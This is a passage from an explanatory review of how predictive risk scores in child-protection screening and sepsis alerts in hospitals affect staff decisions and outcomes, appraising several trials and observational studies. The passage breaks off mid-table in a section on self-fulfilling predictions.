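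The result depends heavily on a small number of children. When teams had the score, about 20 fewer children were in the worst 1 percent, a comparison that Grimon and Mills had not planned in advance. Each group had roughly 2,340 children, so an average fall of 0.05 standard deviations adds up to about 117 across the group. Children in the worst 1 percent were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. If the 20 averaged about 6, they would account for the whole effect. Preventing severe harm to 20 children would be a large benefit, but a result that depends on so few could easily be different in another trial.

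### Choosing different children without following the score

Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see the score. They were no more likely to investigate high-scoring reports than low-scoring ones, and access to the score barely changed that.

This may be partly because state law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the family's history. Also, thirty percent of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

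To find out whether teams were choosing better, Grimon and Mills looked at the children the teams did not investigate. In an invented example, 10 of 100 reported children are heading for a serious injury, and a team can investigate 30 families. Without the score, the team picks 3 of the 10 and misses 7. With the score, it still investigates 30 families but picks 6 of the 10 and misses 4. Because random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, fewer later injuries among the uninvestigated children in the group with the score suggest that teams chose better.

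In the trial, among children whom teams did not investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, though the p-value was a little above 0.05. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the group without the score.

The size of the effect is hard to explain, though. The uninvestigated children made up about 70 percent of the sample, so they account for 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 of the overall fall of 0.05. The remainder implies that hospital visits also fell slightly among investigated children. If teams had moved riskier children into that group, its visits should have risen unless the investigations helped. Investigations and the services that followed would have had to prevent nearly all of the extra harm, which is a lot to expect. The estimates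 are imprecise enough to fit a smaller benefit from investigation too, but then the tool's overall effect would probably also be smaller than the headline figure.

### What the teams wrote down

To find out how a score could improve decisions if the teams didn't follow it, Grimon and Mills examined the notes that teams typed during their discussions.

The researchers used software that groups texts by meaning to sort the notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tested whether those topics could predict which teams had access to the score. The AUC was about 0.55, which is only a little better than guessing but was enough to show that the notes differed between teams with and without the score.

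Next they counted words. Teams with access were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). The increase in time words appeared mainly for families with scores in the top three-fifths.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could consider the new report with that history in mind. For instance, a team that sees a score of 18 already knows that the family has a long record, so it can spend its time asking whether the new report is about the same problem as before or whether someone dangerous has just moved in. Under this explanation, the score is useful because it helps teams focus on facts that are missing from the model's data.

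The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits the explanation. When a team's notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations. It had no effect in the other cases. The pattern was nearly the same for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes. But children in complicated cases also faced more harm to begin with, so any helpful change could have had a larger effect there.

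The word counts are weaker evidence. Grimon and Mills chose the groups of words based on how they thought the tool might work. The time group includes "history" and "prior", which a note-taker might write simply because the team was discussing a score based on the family's history. The trial also had no group that got only a reminder to consider the family's past, which might have worked as well as the score.

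If the explanation is right, forcing teams to follow the score might add little. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score, and about 0.1 above when they did. A default to investigate like Allegheny's would have caught many children in serious danger when teams lacked the score, but few when they had it. This comparison covers only a small group, and the difference has a p-value of 0.07.

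Access to the score also seemed to remove a racial gap in investigations. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With access, the rates were similar. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper reported highly significant evidence that the tool reduced disparities in harm, but Grimon and Mills traced this to an error in how their statistical software combined the results. The current estimates of those reductions are large but not statistically significant.

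### Teams that had already made up their minds

Douglas County started a year-long randomized trial of its own tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Teams were randomly assigned to see the score or not. The Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes how the developers had checked the tool against records of severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents.

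A research group led by the sociologist Martin Eiermann, which included Wildeman, obtained video recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Only some of these reports were discussed by teams with access to the score. The transcripts show how caseworkers talked about a score as soon as they saw it, which court records and hotline data cannot show.

Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range frustrating because they had only two choices, to investigate or not. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the score. They could have agreed on a level of risk high enough to justify a visit, but no team did.

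Caseworkers quickly accepted scores that matched their team's view and explained away most of those that conflicted with it. One caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the actual score was 15, asked about the family's history, and decided to "stick with 8". Another team closed a report that had scored 19, explaining that the agency had already investigated the family's past problems.

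Some of these objections were sound. The model's inputs did not include the new allegation, and a team might know that a social worker was already visiting the family. Others rested on a misunderstanding. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model didn't use criminal records. All of them had attended a three-hour training session, but it did not cover the technical details.

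The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to close a physical abuse report that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, the team looked again at some cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, a team had planned to close a sexual abuse report because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, caseworkers alerted the colleagues handling that case.

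Wildeman and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations across the recorded reports. They found no significant association, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed decisions. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval in which the odds of an investigation for a child scoring 20 could be anywhere from about 85 percent lower to three times as high as for a child scoring 1. Such a test can also mislead, since teams in the Colorado trial investigated high and low scorers at similar rates while children's outcomes improved. The conversations are much better evidence of whether the scores changed decisions.

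Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also worked on the transcripts, published the results of the wider Douglas County trial in 2025. Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. According to Grimon and Mills, discussions also became a little shorter, but the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children. The pandemic disrupted the trial. It also randomized which teams had the score each day, not which families, so a family first discussed by a team without the score could go to a team with it when reported again. Most reports involved families who had been reported before, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. The trial therefore leaves open whether the tool made children safer.

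The timing of the score may help to explain why it seemed to have so little effect on the Douglas teams. They opened it after finishing their initial discussion and reaching an assessment. In the other Colorado trial, the team saw the score after someone read the report aloud and before deliberating. People who have just stated an opinion in front of colleagues have a reason to defend it, whereas seeing the score earlier can affect which questions they ask. Neither county tried both orders, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it would be easy to test.

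### Morning and afternoon sessions

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large western county that introduced its tool in December 2021. Because of a limitation in the county's software, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Supervisors and caseworkers signed up for sessions to suit their schedules.

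Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score made teams less likely to accept low-risk reports and had no clear effect on high-risk ones. When teams did accept a low-risk report, they more often chose an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. The effects were modest and largest in the first months.

These results warrant caution. The data contain about 130,000 observations, each of one child in one report, but the main analysis uses only 6,845. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but the paper's discussion of its limitations says that such a design was impossible. It would have required comparing morning and afternoon sessions before and after the tool arrived, and the county's earlier timestamps were too unreliable to tell the sessions apart.

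The only comparison left is between morning and afternoon teams after the tool arrived. Morning teams accepted 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams accepted 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. Nobody can say how much of this difference existed before December 2021.

The estimates also change as the analysis adjusts for more factors. For low-risk reports, the estimated fall in formal investigations shrinks from about 16 percentage points in a simple model to about 1 point after adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the details of the report. The fall in overall acceptance is more stable, at about 9 points in the fully adjusted model, but most of the fall in that model comes from fewer *informal* assessments. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that teams moved families onto the gentler track.

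Results for later outcomes are mixed. One analysis links use of the tool to a drop of about 3 percentage points in the share of children reported again within two years. In another, with a smaller sample, the share was 56 percent when teams used the tool and 51 percent when they didn't. Neither comparison adjusts for the kinds of cases in which teams chose to look at the score.

### Why an effect might fade

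Haim and Vaithianathan found that the effects weakened even as teams recorded using the tool more often. An agency that tracked only use would have thought adoption was going well.

Perhaps teams were opening the score out of habit and no longer thinking about it. The model may instead have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. Or caseworkers may have applied what they learned from morning scores in the afternoon too, which would shrink the difference between the sessions.

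If learning were the main reason, the county's overall decisions should have shifted after the tool arrived and not shifted back. Haim and Vaithianathan saw no substantial change in the overall trends. This is evidence against a large lasting effect, but those trends could easily fail to show a small one limited to low-risk reports.

In Colorado, by contrast, Grimon and Mills found that harm fell by similar amounts for children who entered the trial in its first three quarters, with no apparent effect for those who entered in the last. The effect may have faded, but the hospital data ended three months after the trial, so the last group had little time to show a benefit. Every family also got access to the score after the trial. The effect in Colorado seems to have lasted about a year, longer than in the western county but too short to compare with Kentucky or Virginia, where the effects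 of recommendations faded over several years.

### Changing the treatment of high-risk children

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), by E. Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo, reports on the trial in Northampton County, which covered 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors there received a score at a later stage, during investigations, when they were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny.

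Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for children at the highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. The children also had fewer maltreatment reports afterward. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

This is the most direct mechanism in the four studies, because supervisors did more for the children the score identified as high-risk. The stage at which the score is used probably matters, because a screening team can only decide whether someone visits the family, while a supervisor during an investigation has more facts and can arrange help or seek a placement.

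Fewer later reports suggest that children were safer but don't prove it. Foster care placements alone could reduce reports, because the children no longer live with the parents whom a neighbor or teacher might have reported. Services could reduce reports by helping families, or increase them by bringing more professionals into the home. Placement also seriously harms some families, and a drop in reports doesn't show that the benefits outweighed that harm.

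Repeat reports and hospital records can lead to different conclusions about a tool's effect. In the Colorado trial, the harm index fell, but repeat reports fell by only about 5 percent, a change that could easily be chance. Someone looking at repeat reports alone would have concluded that the tool did little. Reports from police fell by 12.5 percent and reports from people working in education rose by 7.6 percent, though neither change was statistically significant.

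### How much the studies really disagree

| Study | When staff saw the score | Effect on decisions | Effect on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Before the team deliberated | Same number of investigations, different children | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm |
| Baron and colleagues | During the investigation | More placements and services at the highest risk | Fewer later reports |
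| Wildeman and colleagues | After the team's first assessment | Two clear changes in the recorded meetings | Not measured |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | During morning sessions | Fewer low-risk reports accepted at first | Conflicting results |

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from what the researchers measured. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found a benefit only in the hospital records. The trial would have looked like a failure if they had examined only the number of investigations, the link between scores and decisions, and repeat reports. Douglas County's tool could have had a similar benefit without anyone noticing, although the transcripts contain few signs of one.

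The Colorado trial was also small. If the true fall in injuries is 21 percent, the trial would have needed about 11,500 children, more than twice as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in them. The true reduction is therefore more likely to be below 21 percent than above it.

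Group discussion may have kept staff in these counties from simply following the score, since a caseworker has to persuade colleagues before acting. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper that uses national data from 2010 to 2023, argues that such deference is common. It finds that agencies that adopt predictive tools do not carry out more investigations but confirm maltreatment in a substantially smaller share of them. The paper attributes this to caseworkers following the algorithm's recommendation when they are short of time.

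The Douglas transcripts and the Colorado data are hard to reconcile with that explanation, at least for team meetings. A lower share of confirmed cases could also have other causes. In the western county, for example, only formal investigations require a finding about whether maltreatment occurred, so an agency that sends more families to informal assessments may confirm fewer cases even if its staff judge cases just as carefully.

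Developers' involvement is another reason to read the results carefully. The most skeptical account, from Douglas County, comes from researchers who had no part in building the tool. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they studied either, but Vaithianathan's center supplied the scores and the record of each family's random assignment, and the study is part of a research program she helps lead. They registered the trial and its main hospital outcomes in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favorable results, though they decided later how to combine those outcomes into an index. Vaithianathan also co-authored the study of morning and afternoon sessions, which found small effects that faded, so a developer's involvement does not always lead to a flattering result.

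## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis alerts are a useful case because many hospitals have them and researchers can count the antibiotics and deaths that follow. An alert can appear at any hour, when the nurse who gets it may be busy with another patient, whereas a child-protection team usually looks at a risk score once, in a meeting about the report that was scored.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that can make organs fail. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the US, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The paper also cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a patient with a 10 percent risk of dying would have a risk of about 10.4 percent after an hour's delay.

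Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, but it is hard to recognize. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) notes that there is no standard way to diagnose sepsis and that experts reviewing the same cases often disagreed.

### From vital signs to an antibiotic

A nurse measures a patient's temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure and enters them in the electronic record. Software combines these with other data, such as blood tests, and shows an alert if the result crosses a cut-off. Someone then has to notice the alert, check the patient and decide whether an infection is likely. If so, a physician orders tests and antibiotics, and a nurse gives the drug. The alert helps only if the patient is tested and treated sooner than they would have been without it.

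Some alerts follow a simple rule, such as the common qSOFA rule, which triggers when a patient has two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion). Other alerts use a risk score from a model trained on past patient records. Epic Systems, a medical-records company, sells the best-known model. The first version, from 2018, was a regression formula, and the second, from 2022, combines many decision trees. A few hospitals have built their own deep-learning models. None of these alerts uses a language model.

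### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity and specificity describe how an alert performs at a given cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 5 percent of whom have sepsis, and an alert with 80 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity:

| | Patients | Alert | No alert |
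|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| No sepsis | 950 | about 143 | about 807 |

Only 40 of the 183 alerts, or 22 percent, are correct. The alert goes off for only 15 percent of patients without sepsis, but they outnumber patients with sepsis 19 to 1. In a unit where 20 percent of patients had sepsis, the same system would produce 160 true alerts and 120 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 57 percent would be correct.

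*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first model at the same sites. But with the cut-off set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

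The workload looks even heavier when counted in alerts instead of patients, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Raising the cut-off reduces false alerts but misses more cases, so the best cut-off depends partly on who receives the alert and how much time they have. Epic said in 2021 that a higher cut-off would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Copying another hospital's cut-off is risky. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare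 in Atlanta. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model.

### A poor model that may have helped

Epic was responding to a study of its first model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. The AUC was only 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18 percent of hospitalizations but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. The study's counts imply that about 12 percent of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

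Even a correct alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient. Among 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7 percent) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the university's researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

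A small randomized trial of the same model had a more encouraging result. The trial covered 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, between August and December 2019, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the software recorded but did not show them for the other 313. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 days in the other group.

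Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argued that the Michigan study measured how well the model performs, but hospitals need to know whether physicians perform better with it. This is the difference between evaluating a model and evaluating the institution that uses it. A poor model can still help if it alerts busy staff to a few patients they would otherwise have reached later.

The model may also have worked better in one study's setting than in the other's. Validations of its first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

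The gain of 1.6 days is surprisingly large for antibiotics that arrived about 40 minutes sooner. If an hour's delay raises mortality by 4 percent, 40 minutes should make only a small difference. The alert may have improved care in other ways. Pharmacists, for instance, said it made them feel more connected to the doctors' decisions. But the trial was small and took place in one emergency department, so luck may have inflated the gain.

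The finding that treatment became faster is more credible because other researchers have found the same. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomized trial of a machine-learning alert in Thailand. In the alert group, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 percent in the other group.

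### Johns Hopkins and San Diego

Two later studies reported fewer deaths with trained models, but neither used random assignment. The first involved TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals, with a sensitivity of 82 percent. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those. At clinicians' request, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ trouble before alerting.

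In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues linked TREWS to fewer deaths, less organ failure and shorter hospital stays among patients whose alerts clinicians promptly confirmed. This suggests that any benefit depends on someone responding. However, prompt responses were not randomly assigned. A doctor may quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with an obvious infection and take longer over a confusing case, who might do worse anyway. An overcrowded ward may also be slow both to answer alerts and to provide other care. Researchers can adjust for how sick the patients were only to the extent that the records show it.

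The second study tested COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. Of the later group, 9.5 percent died in the hospital. A statistical model trained on the earlier period predicted that 11.4 percent would have died without the alert, an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths.

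More than half of the estimated 1.9-point fall in mortality comes from a statistical model's forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3 percent before the launch. The forecast may be right, since it accounts for trends and for how sick the patients were. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

Faster treatment also seems unlikely to have saved so many lives. A drop from 11.4 to 9.5 percent is a relative fall of 17 percent. At 4 percent an hour, the average sepsis patient would have needed treatment more than four hours sooner. Yet the share who received antibiotics on time was only 1.8 percentage points higher than expected. The alert could have improved care in ways this measure misses, but the true effect on deaths is probably smaller than the estimate.

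### A simple rule on hospital wards

The largest randomized trial in this group, SCREEN, published in 2025, tested alerts based on qSOFA, which is a rule rather than a trained model. The trial ran on wards in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. According to a detailed appraisal in Critical Care Reviews, the results cover 60,055 admissions to 43 wards.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the alert and groups of wards switch to it at different times, in random order. The software ran on all the wards from the start, but staff didn't see its alerts until their ward switched. This let the researchers compare patients who triggered a visible alert with patients who triggered a hidden one.

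| Outcome | Visible alert | Silent alert | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in the hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Started dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
| Had a "code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| Caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |
| Had new multidrug-resistant organisms | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds 12% lower |

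The crude death rates were nearly identical, but the adjusted risk of death was 15 percent lower with the alert (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23 percent). The two results differ because more of the visible-alert period fell later in the trial, during the pandemic. In the visible-alert group, 11.8 percent of patients had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2 percent in the other group.

The adjusted figure is better because the analysis can use the months when some wards had the alert and others did not. It implies that about 3.7 percent of patients in the alert group would have died without the alert. But adjusting for the pandemic differently could change the result, and the hospitals converted some wards to intensive care during the trial. SCREEN is good evidence that an alert can reduce deaths, though it would be more convincing if the crude rates had also differed.

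The alert changed treatment. Among patients who met the rule, 14.4 percent received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8 percent when it was silent. During their stay on the ward, 80.8 percent started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2 percent.

Giving more antibiotics can save patients with sepsis but harm patients who don't have it. Antibiotics can cause *C. difficile* infection by killing the bacteria that normally keep it in check, and heavy use encourages resistance. The higher rate of *C. difficile* in SCREEN fits these concerns, but the lower rate of resistant organisms does not. The increase in kidney treatment is also worrying, though nobody knows whether the extra sepsis treatment caused it.

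The COMPOSER study can't be used to answer this question because it covered only patients who had sepsis. In the example of 1,000 patients, it would have left out all 143 people with false alerts. If doctors gave even a fifth of them antibiotics as a precaution, about 29 people would get a drug they might not need. Hospitals have to weigh that against the benefit to the 40 patients with true alerts, some of whom were already receiving antibiotics.

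### Before and after in Britain and the United States

Most hospitals introduce alerts everywhere at once, so researchers can only compare the periods before and after. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower with alerts, but there was no clear change in admissions to intensive care. Such a combined estimate can be misleading if hospitals were already improving.

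*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) studied four of the trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four after the trusts introduced screening tools, and any of them could have reported this as a success.

The main analysis covers about 608,000 patients at three of the trusts. After adjustment for earlier trends, the season and the patients' age and health, only one trust still showed a statistically significant fall in the odds of death. The fall was 14 percent according to the text but 17 percent according to the detailed results. The estimated falls at the other two trusts were 7 and 4 percent, which could be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a useful effect there.

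The successful trust's alert used blood tests as well as vital signs. Deaths there did not fall in the same way among patients with stomach or upper-gut bleeding, whom a sepsis alert shouldn't help, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. However, mortality at the trust had been rising and then began a steady decline, which could reflect other changes around the same time. Honeyford and colleagues found that the introduction of electronic records was itself associated with changes in mortality.

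At the other two trusts, deaths fell among older patients but not younger ones. One of these trusts used a paper form, so some of the benefit of screening may come from reminding staff to think about sepsis, whatever technology they use.

The alerts in this study were basic. Honeyford and colleagues counted 85 trusts with electronic records, of which 59 used a digital sepsis alert, usually based on a score that nurses can add up on paper. They found no evidence that any trust was using its records for a trained model, so the study can't show how well Epic's new model works.

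*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, covers 101,138 encounters in one health system, 14,254 of them in the four months after clinicians could see the model's scores. In that period, 1.21 percent of patients died in the hospital, compared with the 1.82 percent predicted by a model trained on earlier data. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, at 43.5 percent instead of 47.0 percent. If the alert caused both differences, it saved lives and spared other patients unnecessary antibiotics.

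Deaths fell by 0.61 percentage points across all patients, which is too large a drop to accept without a comparison group. If 7 percent of those patients had sepsis, as in the 2021 Michigan study, and the alert helped only them, their death rate would have had to fall by almost 9 percentage points (0.61 ÷ 0.07). In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, roughly 7 to 13 percent of sepsis patients died in the hospital, so a drop that large would mean the alert prevented most deaths among sepsis patients.

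Other changes probably contributed. The period with the alert ran from August 21 to December 26, 2024, so it missed most of the winter, when the odds of death at the British trusts were 10 to 17 percent higher. Sepsis was also less common after the launch. Earlier treatment might have prevented a few cases, but the hospitals could also have been seeing a healthier mix of patients. The preprint is some evidence that antibiotic use did not surge, but it is weak evidence that the alert saved lives.

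### Who has to act on an alert

People who receive many false alerts start to ignore correct ones too, which is known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

Nurses at San Diego acknowledged all but about 6 percent of COMPOSER's alerts, and in more than half of their responses they said they would notify a doctor immediately. The average nurse received 1.65 alerts a month, partly because the model was designed to return "indeterminate" for patients unlike those it had learned from. Boussina and colleagues chose to alert nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency physician may be responsible for 15 to 20 patients and not have the right chart open.

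Acknowledging an alert takes only a click, so a high acknowledgment rate doesn't prove that anyone acted. Among patients in SCREEN who triggered a visible alert, nurses acknowledged it for 73 percent, but only 14 percent had a blood test for lactate, a sign of severe sepsis, within 12 hours. Some patients may not have needed the test, since the rule also flags people who don't have sepsis.

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina assigned the handling of sepsis alerts to particular nurses. An earlier attempt to improve sepsis care there had caused alarm fatigue. The new system, Sepsis Watch, uses a deep-learning model and started in November 2018, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. Rapid-response nurses, who normally help with patients whose condition is getting worse, review the high-risk emergency patients on an iPad. When the model flags a patient,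 a nurse calls the physician responsible. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment until it is complete.

This arrangement spares physicians a stream of pop-ups but gives nurses the awkward task of calling a doctor, who usually has more authority, about a patient the nurse may never have seen. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious, and asked why the model had flagged the patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, a nurse, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

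Researchers spent more than 30 hours observing work at Duke and conducted 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators. The new system had disrupted how doctors and nurses usually shared information and made decisions. Nurses had to find a way to tell doctors about a risk score without seeming to challenge their judgment. They also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* explains. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call what the nurses did "repair work" in Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*.

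Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that compliance with a standard set of early sepsis treatments doubled after its sepsis alert system launched. This is a simple before-and-after comparison from the organization that built the system, and the nurses assigned to work with it and the extra attention to sepsis may account for much of the improvement. A hospital that bought the same software without assigning nurses to this work might get a much worse result.

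Honeyford and colleagues interviewed 22 nurses and senior doctors at three British trusts and found that alerts seemed most useful on general wards, where there are fewer senior staff per patient than in intensive care. Less experienced staff said that an alert gave them the confidence to investigate and call someone senior. Having an outreach team available day and night to come to a patient who was getting worse also seemed to help.

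Competing alerts made matters worse. At two of the trusts, a sepsis warning appeared whenever someone opened or closed the patient's record, until staff dealt with it. The third used an icon that changed color. Two of the three had deliberately limited how many pop-up alerts of any kind their staff saw. Staff at two trusts also said that heavy workloads delayed their responses and that they sometimes entered measurements late. The alert can't use measurements that are still on paper, so late entry delays the warning.

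These interviews help explain why the same alert could work in one hospital and fail in another, but they don't show which arrangement saves the most lives. All three trusts run large, well-resourced city hospitals, and the researchers interviewed no junior doctors. A trial could give every ward the same alert and randomly assign outreach teams to some of them.

### A language model that grades the doctors

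San Diego has also tested a language model that gave doctors feedback after they had treated a patient. US hospitals must report how well they follow SEP-1, a federal checklist for sepsis care that affects their payments. Checking one patient's record against the checklist takes 63 steps. The hospitals normally report only 20 cases a month, so a doctor might hear about a mistake three or four months later, or never.

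In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Boussina, Allison and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check patients' records when they left the emergency department. They randomly assigned 66 physicians to receive either rapid feedback or the usual feedback. Physicians in the rapid-feedback group got an email about each case, with advice on what to do or write differently if the care had failed the checklist. Sometimes the director of the sepsis program also phoned them.

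The physicians who received prompt feedback met the standard in 82.9 percent of cases, compared with 70.1 percent for the others. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, but with only 301 patients the trial could have missed a real benefit.

Nearly all of the improvement came from one checklist item, which calls for 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 liters for a 70-kilogram patient. A doctor can give less and still pass by recording a good reason, such as heart failure. The failure rate on this item was 1.7 percent with prompt feedback and 13.2 percent without it. More patients in the feedback group received the full amount of fluid, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better explanations in the records instead of different treatment.

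The trial tested the whole feedback program, including the emails and phone calls, so it can't show how much the language model contributed. Experts reviewed every case and made the final decision on whether the care had met the standard, agreeing with the model 92 percent of the time. One of those experts was the director who phoned the physicians, which could have influenced the results. Clariyon owns the tool, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and the company's chief medical officer co-wrote the paper.

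Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, rewards hospitals for complying with SEP-1, so better compliance benefits a hospital even if patients do no better. One review found no strong evidence that following SEP-1 improves survival. A hospital could use quick feedback to raise its score and income mainly by teaching doctors to write better notes.

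## How a model in use changes the records it is judged by

When hospital staff act on a prediction model's score, they can change the patient's outcome, whether anyone records it, and the data used for the next score. Developers then use those records to judge the model and train its replacement. As a result, the model's AUC can rise even if using it harmed patients, or fall even if using it helped them.

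### A prediction that makes itself come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to keep treating the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment was helping.

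In this invented example, the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumors and 100 with slow-growing ones. If doctors give everyone radiotherapy, 40 of the patients with fast-growing tumors and 70 of those with slow-growing tumors survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumors survive that long, but still 70 of those with slow-growing tumors do.

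The model gives only two different scores, so many pairs of patients tie, and each tie counts as half. As van Amsterdam and colleagues show in a 2023 draft, the AUC is then a simple average:

AUC = ½ × (share of survivors with the higher score + share of deaths with the lower score)

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat only slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
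| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 70 | 70 |
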